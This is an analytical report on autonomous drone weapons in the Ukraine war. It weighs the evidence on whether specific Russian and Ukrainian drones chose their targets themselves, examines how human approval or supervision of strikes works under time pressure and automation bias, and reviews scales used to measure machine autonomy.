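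The attack took place about five months before Bondar's first examples of V2Us without modems. V2Us recovered around the time of the attack could receive commands over the phone network, so an operator might have spotted the vehicles and sent the drones in. The best evidence of autonomous behaviour therefore comes from a period when the drones could still have had operators. The later drones provide the best evidence that no operator was involved, but their attacks are less well documented. The two sets of evidence make each other more plausible, but together they don't establish that any single flight was fully autonomous.

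Observers on the ground would have seen the same thing if, for example, the crew had entered the market's coordinates in advance and told the drones to gather above it before diving. They can't tell whether the drones changed targets without knowing the original target. If investigators recovered a stored route leading somewhere else, the case for a change of target would be much stronger.

It is also uncertain how the drones flew in formation, which is a different task from choosing a target. Beskrestnov said that coloured markings on their wings helped them recognise one another, which would allow them to fly as a group without radio. Bondar finds this consistent with their behaviour but calls it an inference. Long War Journal presumes that the drones could instead have communicated over their mobile or Wi-Fi equipment.

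Long War Journal suggests two reasons the software might have chosen the market, if it did. The V2U might have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its developers might have decided that it should attack civilian vehicles because soldiers often use them. Calibre Defence notes that software can recognise armoured vehicles fairly easily, but a civilian car carrying soldiers looks like any other unless the camera records them getting in.

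### What the V2U's detector recognises

Bondar says the V2U reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a widely used open-source detector. She adds that it recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity from contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which would sort objects by what they are.

This seems inconsistent with the program she names. Like other detectors, YOLOv5 gives each object a class label, such as "car" or "person", which is classification in the ordinary sense. It also normally examines one picture at a time, so it does not recognise objects by their motion, although a separate tracker can follow movement between pictures.

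Several explanations could reconcile the two statements. Bondar may mean that the program has no understanding of what a vehicle is for or whether it is a lawful target, which is true of any detector. The developers may have trained it with a single broad class, such as "target", so its label carried almost no information. Or the detector may find objects while a simpler tracker, like the standard Molniya's, guides the dive by contrast and motion. The published account does not show which explanation is right.

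If the V2U's detector has separate classes for lorries, cars and people, investigators who recovered a wreck could use the list of classes to learn what its makers wanted it to recognise. There is no such list if the drone only follows whatever moves and stands out.

### The MS001

In mid-2025, Major General Vladyslav Klochkov of the Ukrainian army described the MS001, a Russian drone developed from the Shahed, as a weapon that analyses what it sees and strikes without outside commands. He said it carries a thermal camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that can run a detector in flight and is also in the V2U.

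This would be a large change for Shahed drones, which normally fly to fixed coordinates. But a camera and a capable computer would also help a drone navigate without satellites or stay on a target that a person had picked. Klochkov also listed a radio modem, so the hardware did not rule out an operator. His description is evidence that the MS001 could carry target-selection software, but it does not document an attack in which the software chose the target.

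### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, with help from Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

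According to their account, people programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station. Once it was close, the software was to choose the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and never reached its intended target. So no one could see which object it would have struck, and the propane tank is an inference from the drone's software.

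Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a Russian news outlet's summary of the investigation, describes the evidence. The drones were Molniyas with cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six drones, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. Officials said the computer's contents were not encrypted, so they could view stored pictures of the terrain and read code indicating what the drone had been trained to attack.

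Radio silence means that the drone was not sending video by radio, but it could still have been receiving commands. The lack of antennas rules out radio commands too. An operator could also have controlled the drone through a trailing fibre-optic cable, but investigators would probably have noticed the spool that the cable unwinds from. Together, these findings make it very likely that nobody could approve or stop the attack once the drone was in the air.

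The drone could have used the stored pictures to find the city and the petrol station without satellite navigation, but so could a drone set to crash at a fixed point. Only the target-recognition code distinguishes this drone from a Shahed that only navigates by camera. If the officials read the code correctly, the drone was designed to look for an object at the end of its flight and steer towards it.

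Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Ukrainian officials showed journalists the debris of two drones that had not exploded. The journalists photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins. As Meduza notes, the article does not show the remains of the drone that caused the deaths. Nvidia therefore confirmed which computer was in the other two drones, but not what software any of them ran. The public has to rely on Ukrainian officials for that, who could read the software but represent a party to the war.

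Bondar called the computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, and said that the attack would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians. The computer alone is weaker evidence than that, because it costs a few hundred dollars, appears in several types of Russian weapon, and could also run terminal lock-on for an operator. The missing antennas and the code are better evidence, since an operator can't start lock-on in a drone without a link.

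### Full autonomy or a preset target

Whether the Zaporizhzhia drone was fully autonomous depends on what counts as its target. If the target was the petrol station, people selected it before launch and the software only chose where to aim, as the operator of a Boomerang drone might move the aim to a tank's track. If the target was a propane tank at the station, the software was to select it from whatever it recognised there.

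The US directive offers a way to test this because it distinguishes a specific target group from a general type of target. "The propane tanks at this petrol station" looks like a specific group, while "any propane tank the drone finds" is a type. A drone with the same detector could therefore be a semi-autonomous weapon if its software confined it to the station, and an autonomous one if it would also attack a matching object elsewhere.

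The published findings do not show whether the code contained such a limit, or what the drone was programmed to do if it recognised no tank. It might have crashed at the programmed point, attacked the next type of object on a list or kept searching the neighbourhood. An official who has read the code could answer these questions, which would show how much of the choice people had left to the software.

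People close to the case describe the drone's role differently. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer that machines were making "decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". On the facts reported, Kushnikov's description is more precise, because people decided to strike a petrol station in a city and left the machine to decide which part of it to hit.

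This doesn't mean that a human gave final approval. Whoever entered the destination may have looked at a map or a satellite picture, but could not see who was at the station when the drone arrived. An operator with a video link could have noticed the people there and turned the drone away, although one willing to attack a petrol station might not have. The evidence also doesn't suggest that the software selected the three people who died. The drone apparently killed them because it hit a wall, which was a failure of steering.

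Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed its trial drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres. Kramer writes that it is unclear why Russia chose them. Fuel tanks may have been convenient for testing a detector because they have a distinctive shape and don't move, but this is only a guess. The choice is troubling regardless of the use of AI, because being convenient for a test would not make a civilian petrol station a military objective.

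### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

Ukraine has tested a comparable weapon. In an interview published on 31 July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, described a drone that chooses its own targets with no radio connection to a pilot (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Fedorov said Ukraine had tried it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Meduza adds that nobody has reported deaths from these attacks.

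Fedorov had run the ministry and was well placed to know. His statement is also awkward for Ukraine, whose defence ministry wrote a few weeks later that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging targets. Both statements could be true if the ministry was describing only drones in regular service, not experiments. However, Fedorov named this weapon among the technologies he might work on if he joined a private company, so he had some reason to present it as promising.

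CSIS found that Ukraine had no formal definition of "autonomous" and that its military used "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems". Fedorov's reported description is more specific because it mentions both the choice of targets and the lack of a link, but it omits what the drone was looking for and how large an area it could search. The test was close to what Russia did in Zaporizhzhia if planners assigned the drone one fuel depot and let it pick a storage tank, but the software had a far wider choice if it searched a whole district for air-defence launchers.

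### A Russian team's software

The evidence for the cases so far comes from wreckage, witnesses and officials. The American company Anthropic has described another project, whose developers used its AI model, Claude, to write their code. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned the accounts of the Russia-based team, which was building software for a group of small one-way attack drones. The work began in mid-May 2026.

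According to Anthropic, the team designed the system for "autonomous lethal engagement". An onboard AI model could select targets, including people, and order the warhead to detonate without human involvement. The team trained its recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine to distinguish friend from enemy, and set its planned missions in front-line Ukrainian cities.

Anthropic could see what the developers were asking for and what they meant the program to do. This is more direct evidence of intention than a wreck usually provides, because a computer in a crashed drone may have several uses. The puzzle of the V2U's detector also does not arise here, because "person" was explicitly one of the types of target.

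Anthropic's account is weaker evidence of what the drones could do. The team used simulation and tested its software on real electronic hardware, but Anthropic does not describe a combat mission or a strike. Sorting vehicles into friendly and enemy from old footage would be especially difficult in a war where both armies drive the same models, so a program instructed to do it could still do it badly.

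Anthropic judged that the developers were probably a small freelance team rather than part of the Russian state. The developers claimed funding from the defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. If they were freelancers, a government's promise to keep people in control might not cover their software. The software would affect how Russian forces fight only if the army adopted it.

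### What wreckage can and cannot prove

For most of these weapons, captured drones are the best evidence outsiders are likely to get. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone with little or no data link may leave no operator's log or video behind. Investigators then have to work backwards from whatever survived the crash, and different finds answer different questions:

| What investigators find | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
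|---|---|---|
| No antenna, modem or cable | Nobody could approve or stop the attack after launch | Whether people or software chose the target |
| Stored pictures of terrain | The area in which the drone could navigate | Whether it would look for a target on arrival |
| A list of target classes | The types of object the software could label | Which types it had orders to attack |
| Code connecting detection to the dive | Whether the drone would attack without a signal from a person | Which object it chose on this flight |
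| A flight log with saved pictures | Which object it marked and followed | Why the detector scored that object highest |

The absence of a part such as an antenna is convincing evidence only if enough of the drone is left, because an explosion can destroy the part. Investigators therefore look for drones that failed to detonate and assume that others of the same type had the same equipment. This assumption is reasonable for drones from one wave of attacks but riskier over a longer period. For example, V2U drones recovered a few months apart had different equipment.

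A drone's object detector may come with labels that its users never needed. Ready-made versions of YOLOv5, for example, can recognise dozens of everyday objects because they were trained on public pictures of them. Finding "person" among the stored labels would therefore not prove that the drone was programmed to attack people. Investigators would also need to find the rule that sets which labels count as targets, and check whether it includes "person".

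If investigators recover the whole program, they can run it on pictures of the place the drone attacked. If the Zaporizhzhia detector marked the propane tanks in every picture of the station but never the pumps, that would be good evidence that the drone was likely to choose the tanks. The test would not reproduce the flight exactly, because a different angle or a patch of glare can change a score and therefore the choice of target.

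A complete log would not fully explain the decision. It might show that the software scored one tank 81 and another 77, then steered towards the first. But the scores come from a very large number of adjustments made during training, and nobody wrote down a reason for preferring one tank. The human reasons are easier to recover in principle, because somebody chose the petrol station, the target classes and the threshold, and the drone's settings may still contain those choices even if they do not identify the person who made them.

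Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could examine the software because its makers had left it unencrypted. Russian developers can encrypt the next version, which would leave only the hardware to inspect. Investigators could still tell from the hardware that no operator was in contact with the drone, but not whether it had been searching for a target or flying to a point that somebody had marked on a map. Inspectors checking compliance with a future treaty would have the same difficulty.

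## What the person who approves or supervises a strike can do

Whether a person's involvement changes what the drone hits depends on what that person can see, how long they have to decide, and what the drone does if they don't answer. None of this can be learned from a working radio in a wreck, which shows only that somebody might have approved the strike or called it off.

### What happens when nobody answers

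If the operator does not respond, the attack is not carried out under human approval (an opt-in design), but it goes ahead under human supervision (an opt-out design).

The difference between opt-in and opt-out matters most when operators can't keep up. At the looser threshold in the earlier example, the detector marked about 15 objects, five of which were real targets. If the operator has time to examine only half of them but judges those correctly, the drone attacks two or three real targets and nothing else under opt-in. Under opt-out, it attacks all five real targets and about five other objects that the operator didn't have time to examine.

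Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, ranks five arrangements from most to least human control:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects and attacks without a person.

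Sharkey, who chairs the campaign group International Committee for Robot Arms Control, accepts only the top two, and the list only if the operator has time to deliberate. He argues that a veto reverses the legal presumption in favour of protecting civilians, because the attack goes ahead unless someone objects. He also rejects compulsory approval of a single target, arguing that people tend to accept what a computer proposes.

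The objection to the veto is the stronger one because it holds however good the operator is, whereas the objection to approval depends on circumstances. A single proposal is a list with one entry, so an operator who can deliberate properly over a list should be able to do so over one target. The time and information available probably matter more than the number of targets on the screen.

### How long the operator has

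The operator has at most the time it takes the drone to reach the target after the target first appears, which is the distance between them divided by the drone's speed. If the target first appears 1 kilometre away, the drone reaches it in 60 seconds at 60 kilometres an hour and in 3.6 seconds at 1,000. A heavy strike drone that detects the target from 40 kilometres away and flies at 1,000 kilometres an hour reaches it in 144 seconds.

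The operator cannot use all of this time. Video takes time to reach the ground station, and the reply takes time to reach the drone. A signal relayed by a satellite in geostationary orbit needs about a quarter of a second each way just to cover the distance, and processing the video adds more. An operator responsible for several drones must also divide the remaining time among them. If *D* is the distance, *v* the speed, *L* the total delay and *n* the number of drones that find a target at the same moment, then

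time per target = (*D*/*v* − *L*) / *n*.

With an assumed delay of 2 seconds and four drones, the results are:

| | Slow drone, target seen at 1 km | Fast drone, target seen at 1 km | Heavy drone, target seen at 40 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 60 km/h | 1,000 km/h | 1,000 km/h |
| Time until arrival | 60 s | 3.6 s | 144 s |
| After link delay | 58 s | 1.6 s | 142 s |
| Per target, with four drones | 14.5 s | 0.4 s | 35.5 s |

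In 0.4 seconds a person can press a button when a light comes on, but can't study a picture. Even the longer times overstate how long operators have to judge a target. Each time they switch screens, they have to work out where that drone is and what its camera is showing. The target may also be too small to identify when it first appears. If the operator can't recognise a lorry until the drone is 500 metres away, the slow drone allows 30 seconds instead of a minute.

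A heavy drone has to release its weapon before it reaches the target. If it drops a bomb from 10 kilometres away, the crew has 108 seconds, minus the link delay, to stop the attack before release. After release, they can stop it only if the bomb accepts commands.

These figures are for a drone that flies straight at whatever it finds. A loitering munition can circle instead, and a heavy drone can fly past and come back, which could give the operator many minutes. Fuel, enemy air defences and the chance that the target will leave limit how long the drone can wait. Programming it to circle until someone answers can give the operator far more time than a faster link or a better screen.

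*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that "on the loop" oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions", partly because decision times are so short. This argument is convincing for the fast drone in the table, but less so for one that circles, provided the link holds.

### What the operator can see and check

Time is useful only if the operator can learn something from it. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines the screens and controls through which people direct such weapons. She gives these conditions for effective control:

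- The interface is usable, meaning that it lets operators do what they need to do.
- The operators have enough training to use it.
- They can observe the weapon's status.
- They can predict how it will behave.
- They can direct it, which includes overriding it or switching it off.

Operators also need to understand the scene around the weapon. Puscas uses a standard model in which people perceive what is there, understand what it means and predict what will happen next. Someone watching a drone's video might see a lorry and a bus, realise that the lorry is carrying ammunition, and foresee that the bus will be beside it when the drone arrives. A detector helps mainly with the first step, seeing the lorry and the bus.

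Coloured boxes like those in the Azov footage let an operator check whether a marked object looks like a lorry and whether anyone is visible beside it. To find out what the lorry is carrying or whether it belongs to a friendly unit, the operator needs another source, such as a second drone or a map of friendly positions, and time to consult it. Puscas reports that many specialists distrust attempts to solve this by simplifying the display, because that hides the complexity without reducing it.

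*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, states that a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a working means of doing so. All three are needed together, because a stop button is useful only if the radio link works and the supervisor notices the problem in time to press it.

People are poor at noticing problems after long uneventful periods. An expert whom Puscas interviewed said that operators in command centres may see nothing happen for a long time and then suddenly have to make sense of an event, which is difficult however good the interface is. Reliable automation can make this worse, because the more dependable it is, the less closely people watch it and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. In Popular Science, Verbruggen compared operators to people in self-driving cars,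 who may grow complacent and react slowly when they suddenly have to drive.

When an operator won't have time to intervene, commanders can exercise some control before launch by restricting the mission's target types, area and duration. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), a draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons includes such restrictions and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Limits set in advance reduce the number of things a drone can hit by mistake, but they can't account for a bus that arrives after launch.

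### When approval becomes a formality

Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare autonomous weapons with decision support systems, which give people information and recommendations, including suggested targets. In principle, a wrong recommendation harms nobody until a person acts on it. They argue that speed and automation bias can remove this protection, leaving operators "passively approving system recommendations". The software then works as a "de facto" autonomous weapon, even though a person formally makes every decision.

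In the detector example, if the operator approves all 15 marked objects, the drone attacks the same 5 real targets and 10 false alarms as it would with no operator, and only 32 per cent of its attacks are on real targets. If the operator approves the real targets and rejects half the false alarms, the share rises to 49 per cent. Rejecting nine in ten false alarms raises it to 83 per cent.

An army could learn something by recording how often its operators refuse to approve targets the software selects. A low refusal rate might mean that the operators are careless or that the software makes few mistakes. Exercises that include known false targets would help show which.

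Blanchard and Bruun describe several ways in which approval can lose its value. Faster recommendations lead to more attacks before better information arrives. Software also filters what operators see, so they may judge a target carefully and still miss something the display left out, even when the software works as its designers intended. The outcome also depends on an army's rules about who may authorise a strike and under what conditions.

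Their example of such rules is Habsora ("Gospel"), an Israeli system that recommends targets in Gaza. People formally authorised the strikes, but the process was reportedly designed to move quickly from recommendation to attack. Sources disagree about how briefly Israeli personnel considered recommendations from a related system, Lavender. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, repeats a figure of 20 seconds but notes that the Israeli military called the figures in press reports baseless. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong.

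Blanchard and Bruun identify a plausible danger but don't measure how common it is. Accidents and experiments provide some evidence.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. The Patriot has a manual mode, in which a person must approve firing at a target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself and a person only supervises.

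Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it more likely that the error would lead to a shootdown. Sharkey gives a simpler explanation, that people had too little time to veto an attack. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is more convincing because extra time would not by itself have corrected the mistaken identification.

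If a crew relies mainly on the display of the system that made the mistake, looking at it for longer may only make them more confident. They need a separate source, such as a flight plan or another radar. The Patriot crews also had many allied aircraft overhead while Iraq's air force stayed on the ground, so even a small error rate could produce many false alarms for each real threat.

Drone operators may feel less pressure to trust the machine than Patriot crews do. A Patriot crew that hesitates may let a missile hit the people it is defending, whereas a drone operator hunting a supply lorry can usually wait.

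Distrusting a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655. Puscas blames a confusing display and too much trust in the ship's Aegis combat system, which the crew failed to challenge. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. If their account is right, telling the crew to trust Aegis less would have been the wrong remedy. Kahn and colleagues call the rejection of good automated advice *algorithm aversion*, the opposite of automation bias.

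### Experiments on automation bias

In a 2023 study, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most of these rounds, they gave an answer, received advice they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

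Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Some of these changes corrected a mistake after good advice, so the figure is not a rate of automation bias. The total also includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the participants and they had no reason to change. Random advice on a two-way choice should disagree with them about half the time, so they probably changed their answers in a little under half of the disagreements.

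Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Reliance on AI may therefore rise with a little familiarity and then fall with greater knowledge.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found a stronger effect in simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a series of eight images, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they thought it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

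| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Initial answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people did worse after a disagreement than if they had guessed. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed 65.1 per cent of their answers when a plain machine disagreed through a text box, and 67.9 per cent when a talking humanoid disagreed.

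Holbrook and colleagues caution that the task did not imitate military procedure. Participants could not check their answers, because the picture that reappeared contained no clue to its missing symbol. A drone operator can often look again or zoom in. The experiments therefore show how readily uncertain people defer to a machine, but not how many real strikes would go wrong.

Sharkey describes an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings that was closer to a military task. Participants used an interface for supervising and reallocating Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, those who only had to approve its choice were significantly less accurate. Sharkey does not give the size of the difference.

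Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested specialists on tasks that suited their work. Other studies did find bias in such specialists, but the evidence was much weaker. Many of the other participants were paid online workers with little reason to check the advice.

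Laboratory figures may therefore overstate the problem for trained crews. But they could understate it, because participants were not exhausted or in danger. People may also trust a tool that is nearly always right more than they trust random advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

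### How much training and design help

The best available comparison involves future army officers. In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and compared their results with those of 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The paper's tables show that cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of rounds with advice and civilians in 23 per cent, but its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. The cadets' rate was about 40 per cent lower in both sets of figures.

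Training may not explain all of that difference. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and civilians only 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, so the civilians had more reason to take advice. The groups also differed in nationality and sex, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier. The experiment did not compare cadets before and after training, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove training made the difference.

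The cadets were influenced more than the civilians by how well tested the source of the advice was said to be. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when they were told the AI or analyst had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they were told testing was unfinished. The civilians' rates were almost identical, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Giving more weight to a well-tested source is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the description was no guide to accuracy because the advice was random in both cases. Cadets who rely on such descriptions could be misled by a manufacturer that exaggerates its testing.

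There is less evidence on interface design, and no published study seems to have measured how much a better display reduces wrongly approved strikes. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which people trusted an AI less blindly when the design made them think for themselves. Designers can do this by requiring people to deliberate before they see the advice, or by giving advice only on request. But Holbrook's participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Making an independent judgement first may help only if people have solid evidence to base it on.

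Puscas describes proposals for keeping supervisors alert, such as asking them to search for particular objects or investigate anomalies. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the software's output independently. Explanations of the software's reasoning that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

Armies can also build checks into their procedures. A writer on The Cove imagines a commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an AI, including 30 seconds for the legal officer's advice. The writer proposes that a second person review riskier strikes, and that the legal officer ask whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. A heavy drone crew with 142 seconds, or the crew of a munition that can keep circling, might have time for these checks, but an operator with 1.6 seconds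 would not.

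## Scales for measuring a drone's autonomy

The three degrees of human control leave out a good deal, since a crew with 142 seconds to check a target and a crew with 1.6 seconds may both be operating human-approved drones. Engineers have tried to be more exact by ranking machines on numbered scales, usually up to 10. A number means little without its scale, because some scales rank how much of a decision a computer takes over and others rank how well an aircraft copes with events in flight. The defence website War on the Rocks observes that writers' levels "rarely agree". The Pentagon's existing drone classes don't help, because according to Air & Space Forces Magazine they are based on size, weight and altitude.

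### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale comes from research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, ranked the ways in which a person and a computer can share a single decision:

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the chosen action | Makes the whole decision |
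| 2 | Works out the options | Chooses one |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Chooses, and may ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action and gives notice before carrying it out | Has plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns what happened |
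| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | Can ask |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to report | May learn what happened |
| 10 | Decides whether to act at all, and whether to report | May learn what happened |

When the scale is applied to the decision to attack, a human-approved engagement is at level 5 or below, a human-supervised one is at level 6, and a fully autonomous one is at level 7 or above. Moving from level 5 to level 6 means the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing, whereas levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports afterwards, which makes no difference to the people at the target. Because the steps are so unequal, the numbers are only ranks, and a drone at level 10 is not twice as autonomous as one at level 5.

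Level 6 also requires that the supervisor have plenty of time to stop the drone. The fast drone in the earlier example allows only 1.6 seconds, so it is closer to level 7, even with a working stop button. A later version of the scale changed the wording to a restricted time for a veto, which would put the same drone back at level 6.

### The Air Force laboratory's control levels

In 2002, a team at the US Air Force Research Laboratory set out its Autonomous Control Levels, which describe what an unmanned aircraft can manage in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A remotely piloted aircraft is at level 0, and one that flies a mission planned in advance is at level 1. At level 2, the mission can change. Aircraft at levels 3 and 4 respond to faults and unexpected events, and those at levels 5 and 6 coordinate and cooperate with other aircraft in real time. From levels 7 to 9, aircraft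 are increasingly able to interpret the battle around them. Level 10 is full autonomy.

Choosing targets of opportunity appears only at level 8, well above flying in a coordinated group. The laboratory's engineers apparently expected aircraft to gain these abilities in that order, but weapons have not developed that way. The Harpy was selecting radars years before the scale existed, though its flying ability would place it near the bottom.

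The opposite mismatch is also possible. An aircraft that coordinates its flight with a crewed fighter could reach level 5 even if the fighter's pilot chooses all of the aircraft's targets. A high control level is good evidence that an aircraft is capable, but it doesn't show who selects the targets.

### ALFUS and its three axes

A washing machine runs through its cycle with no help from anyone, yet few people would call it highly autonomous. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, use this example to argue that independence from people is only part of what matters. They wrote the framework for a working group that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored. It rates an unmanned system on three axes:

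- **Mission complexity** covers how many subtasks the mission has, how much planning the machine does during it, and how much it must work with others.
- **Environmental complexity** covers terrain, weather, obstacles, jamming, decoys and how quickly the surroundings change.
- **Human independence** covers how much of the planning and control the machine does without people.

Each axis runs from 0 to 10, with descriptions at a few reference levels. For human independence, they include how much of the mission a person spends interacting with the machine:

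| Level | The person's role | Share of mission time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Controls the machine remotely | Not stated |
| 1 | Decides, and sets points on the route | 66–95% |
| 4 | Approves decisions and sets tactical goals | 36–65% |
| 7 | Sets strategic goals and receives information | 6–35% |
| 10 | Hardly interacts | Close to zero |

These two measures can conflict in an attack. Suppose a loitering munition flies by itself for 36 minutes of a 40-minute mission, and its operator spends the other 4 inspecting a target and approving the strike. The operator is involved for 10 per cent of the mission, which suggests level 7, but requiring the operator's approval suggests level 4. If the operator approves in 3 seconds, the share of time falls almost to zero and the munition appears to be at level 10. Time is a reasonable measure of workload, but it gives very little weight to a short decision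 that determines whether someone dies.

The working group proposed scoring the environment by dividing the number of choices open to the machine by the number of correct ones. A ground robot crossing a flat, empty field can go anywhere, so the ratio is 1. If no move is correct, the ratio is infinite. The group had movement in mind, but the calculation also suits target selection. In the earlier detector example, the ratio is 200 when 5 of the 1,000 objects are real targets and 2 when 500 are, so a score from a test range full of tanks would be a poor guide to performance over a town.

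Evaluators score each axis by breaking the mission into tasks, rating each task on several measures, and averaging the results with weights for importance. The scores are less exact than they look. In one worked example, Huang and colleagues multiply a rating of 6 by 1 and a rating of 8 by 1.2, then divide the total by 2 to get 7.8. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights and give about 7.1. With the same weights, their method would turn two perfect ratings of 10 into a score of 11 on a ten-point scale. They acknowledge that they had not settled whether the weights should add up to a fixed total.

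Combining the three axes into one number loses still more. Huang and colleagues consider three machines with these scores:

| | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Second machine | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Third machine | 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |

The second machine does a simple job with little human involvement, while the third does a complicated job in easy surroundings. For a weapon, that difference matters more than the total score. The working group generally thought a single index was too simple.

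It is also unclear whether ALFUS covers loitering munitions. Its definition of an unmanned system excludes missiles, rockets and their submunitions but includes "unattended munitions". The Okhotnik clearly qualifies, but the Lancet is harder to classify because it flies like a small unmanned aircraft and ends its flight like a missile.

### Why one level per machine misleads

By 2012 the US armed forces had spent much time and money defining levels of autonomy, and their advisers on the Defense Science Board told them to stop. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the board's report, argues that a system can be at several levels at once, because people and computers divide each function differently. The division also changes during a mission. The board adds that designers who aim for a level concentrate on the machine and neglect the people who must work with it.

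The level of autonomy can vary within a single Lancet attack. Software does much of the steering while the munition flies to the area its crew has chosen. The operator then looks through the camera and picks a lorry, so target selection is at level 1 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Software follows the lorry during the dive. If jamming cuts the link, nobody can stop the attack, which puts the decision to abort at level 7 or above. Because the levels differ so much between tasks, neither a single number nor an average describes the flight accurately.

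The board thought that Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, and that many planners had misread his levels as a series of engineering goals, each harder than the last. But a designer can move a weapon from level 5 to level 7 by deleting the request for approval, which takes less engineering than building a good screen for the operator.

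The board proposed that, instead of assigning levels, designers ask which tasks the computer does for the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander, how that division changes from launch to landing, and what drawbacks each gain brings elsewhere. One such drawback is the need for staff, as the board found that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single unmanned combat air patrol. The framework gives no score, so it is less convenient for comparing drones, but it focuses on how people and the computer divide the work.

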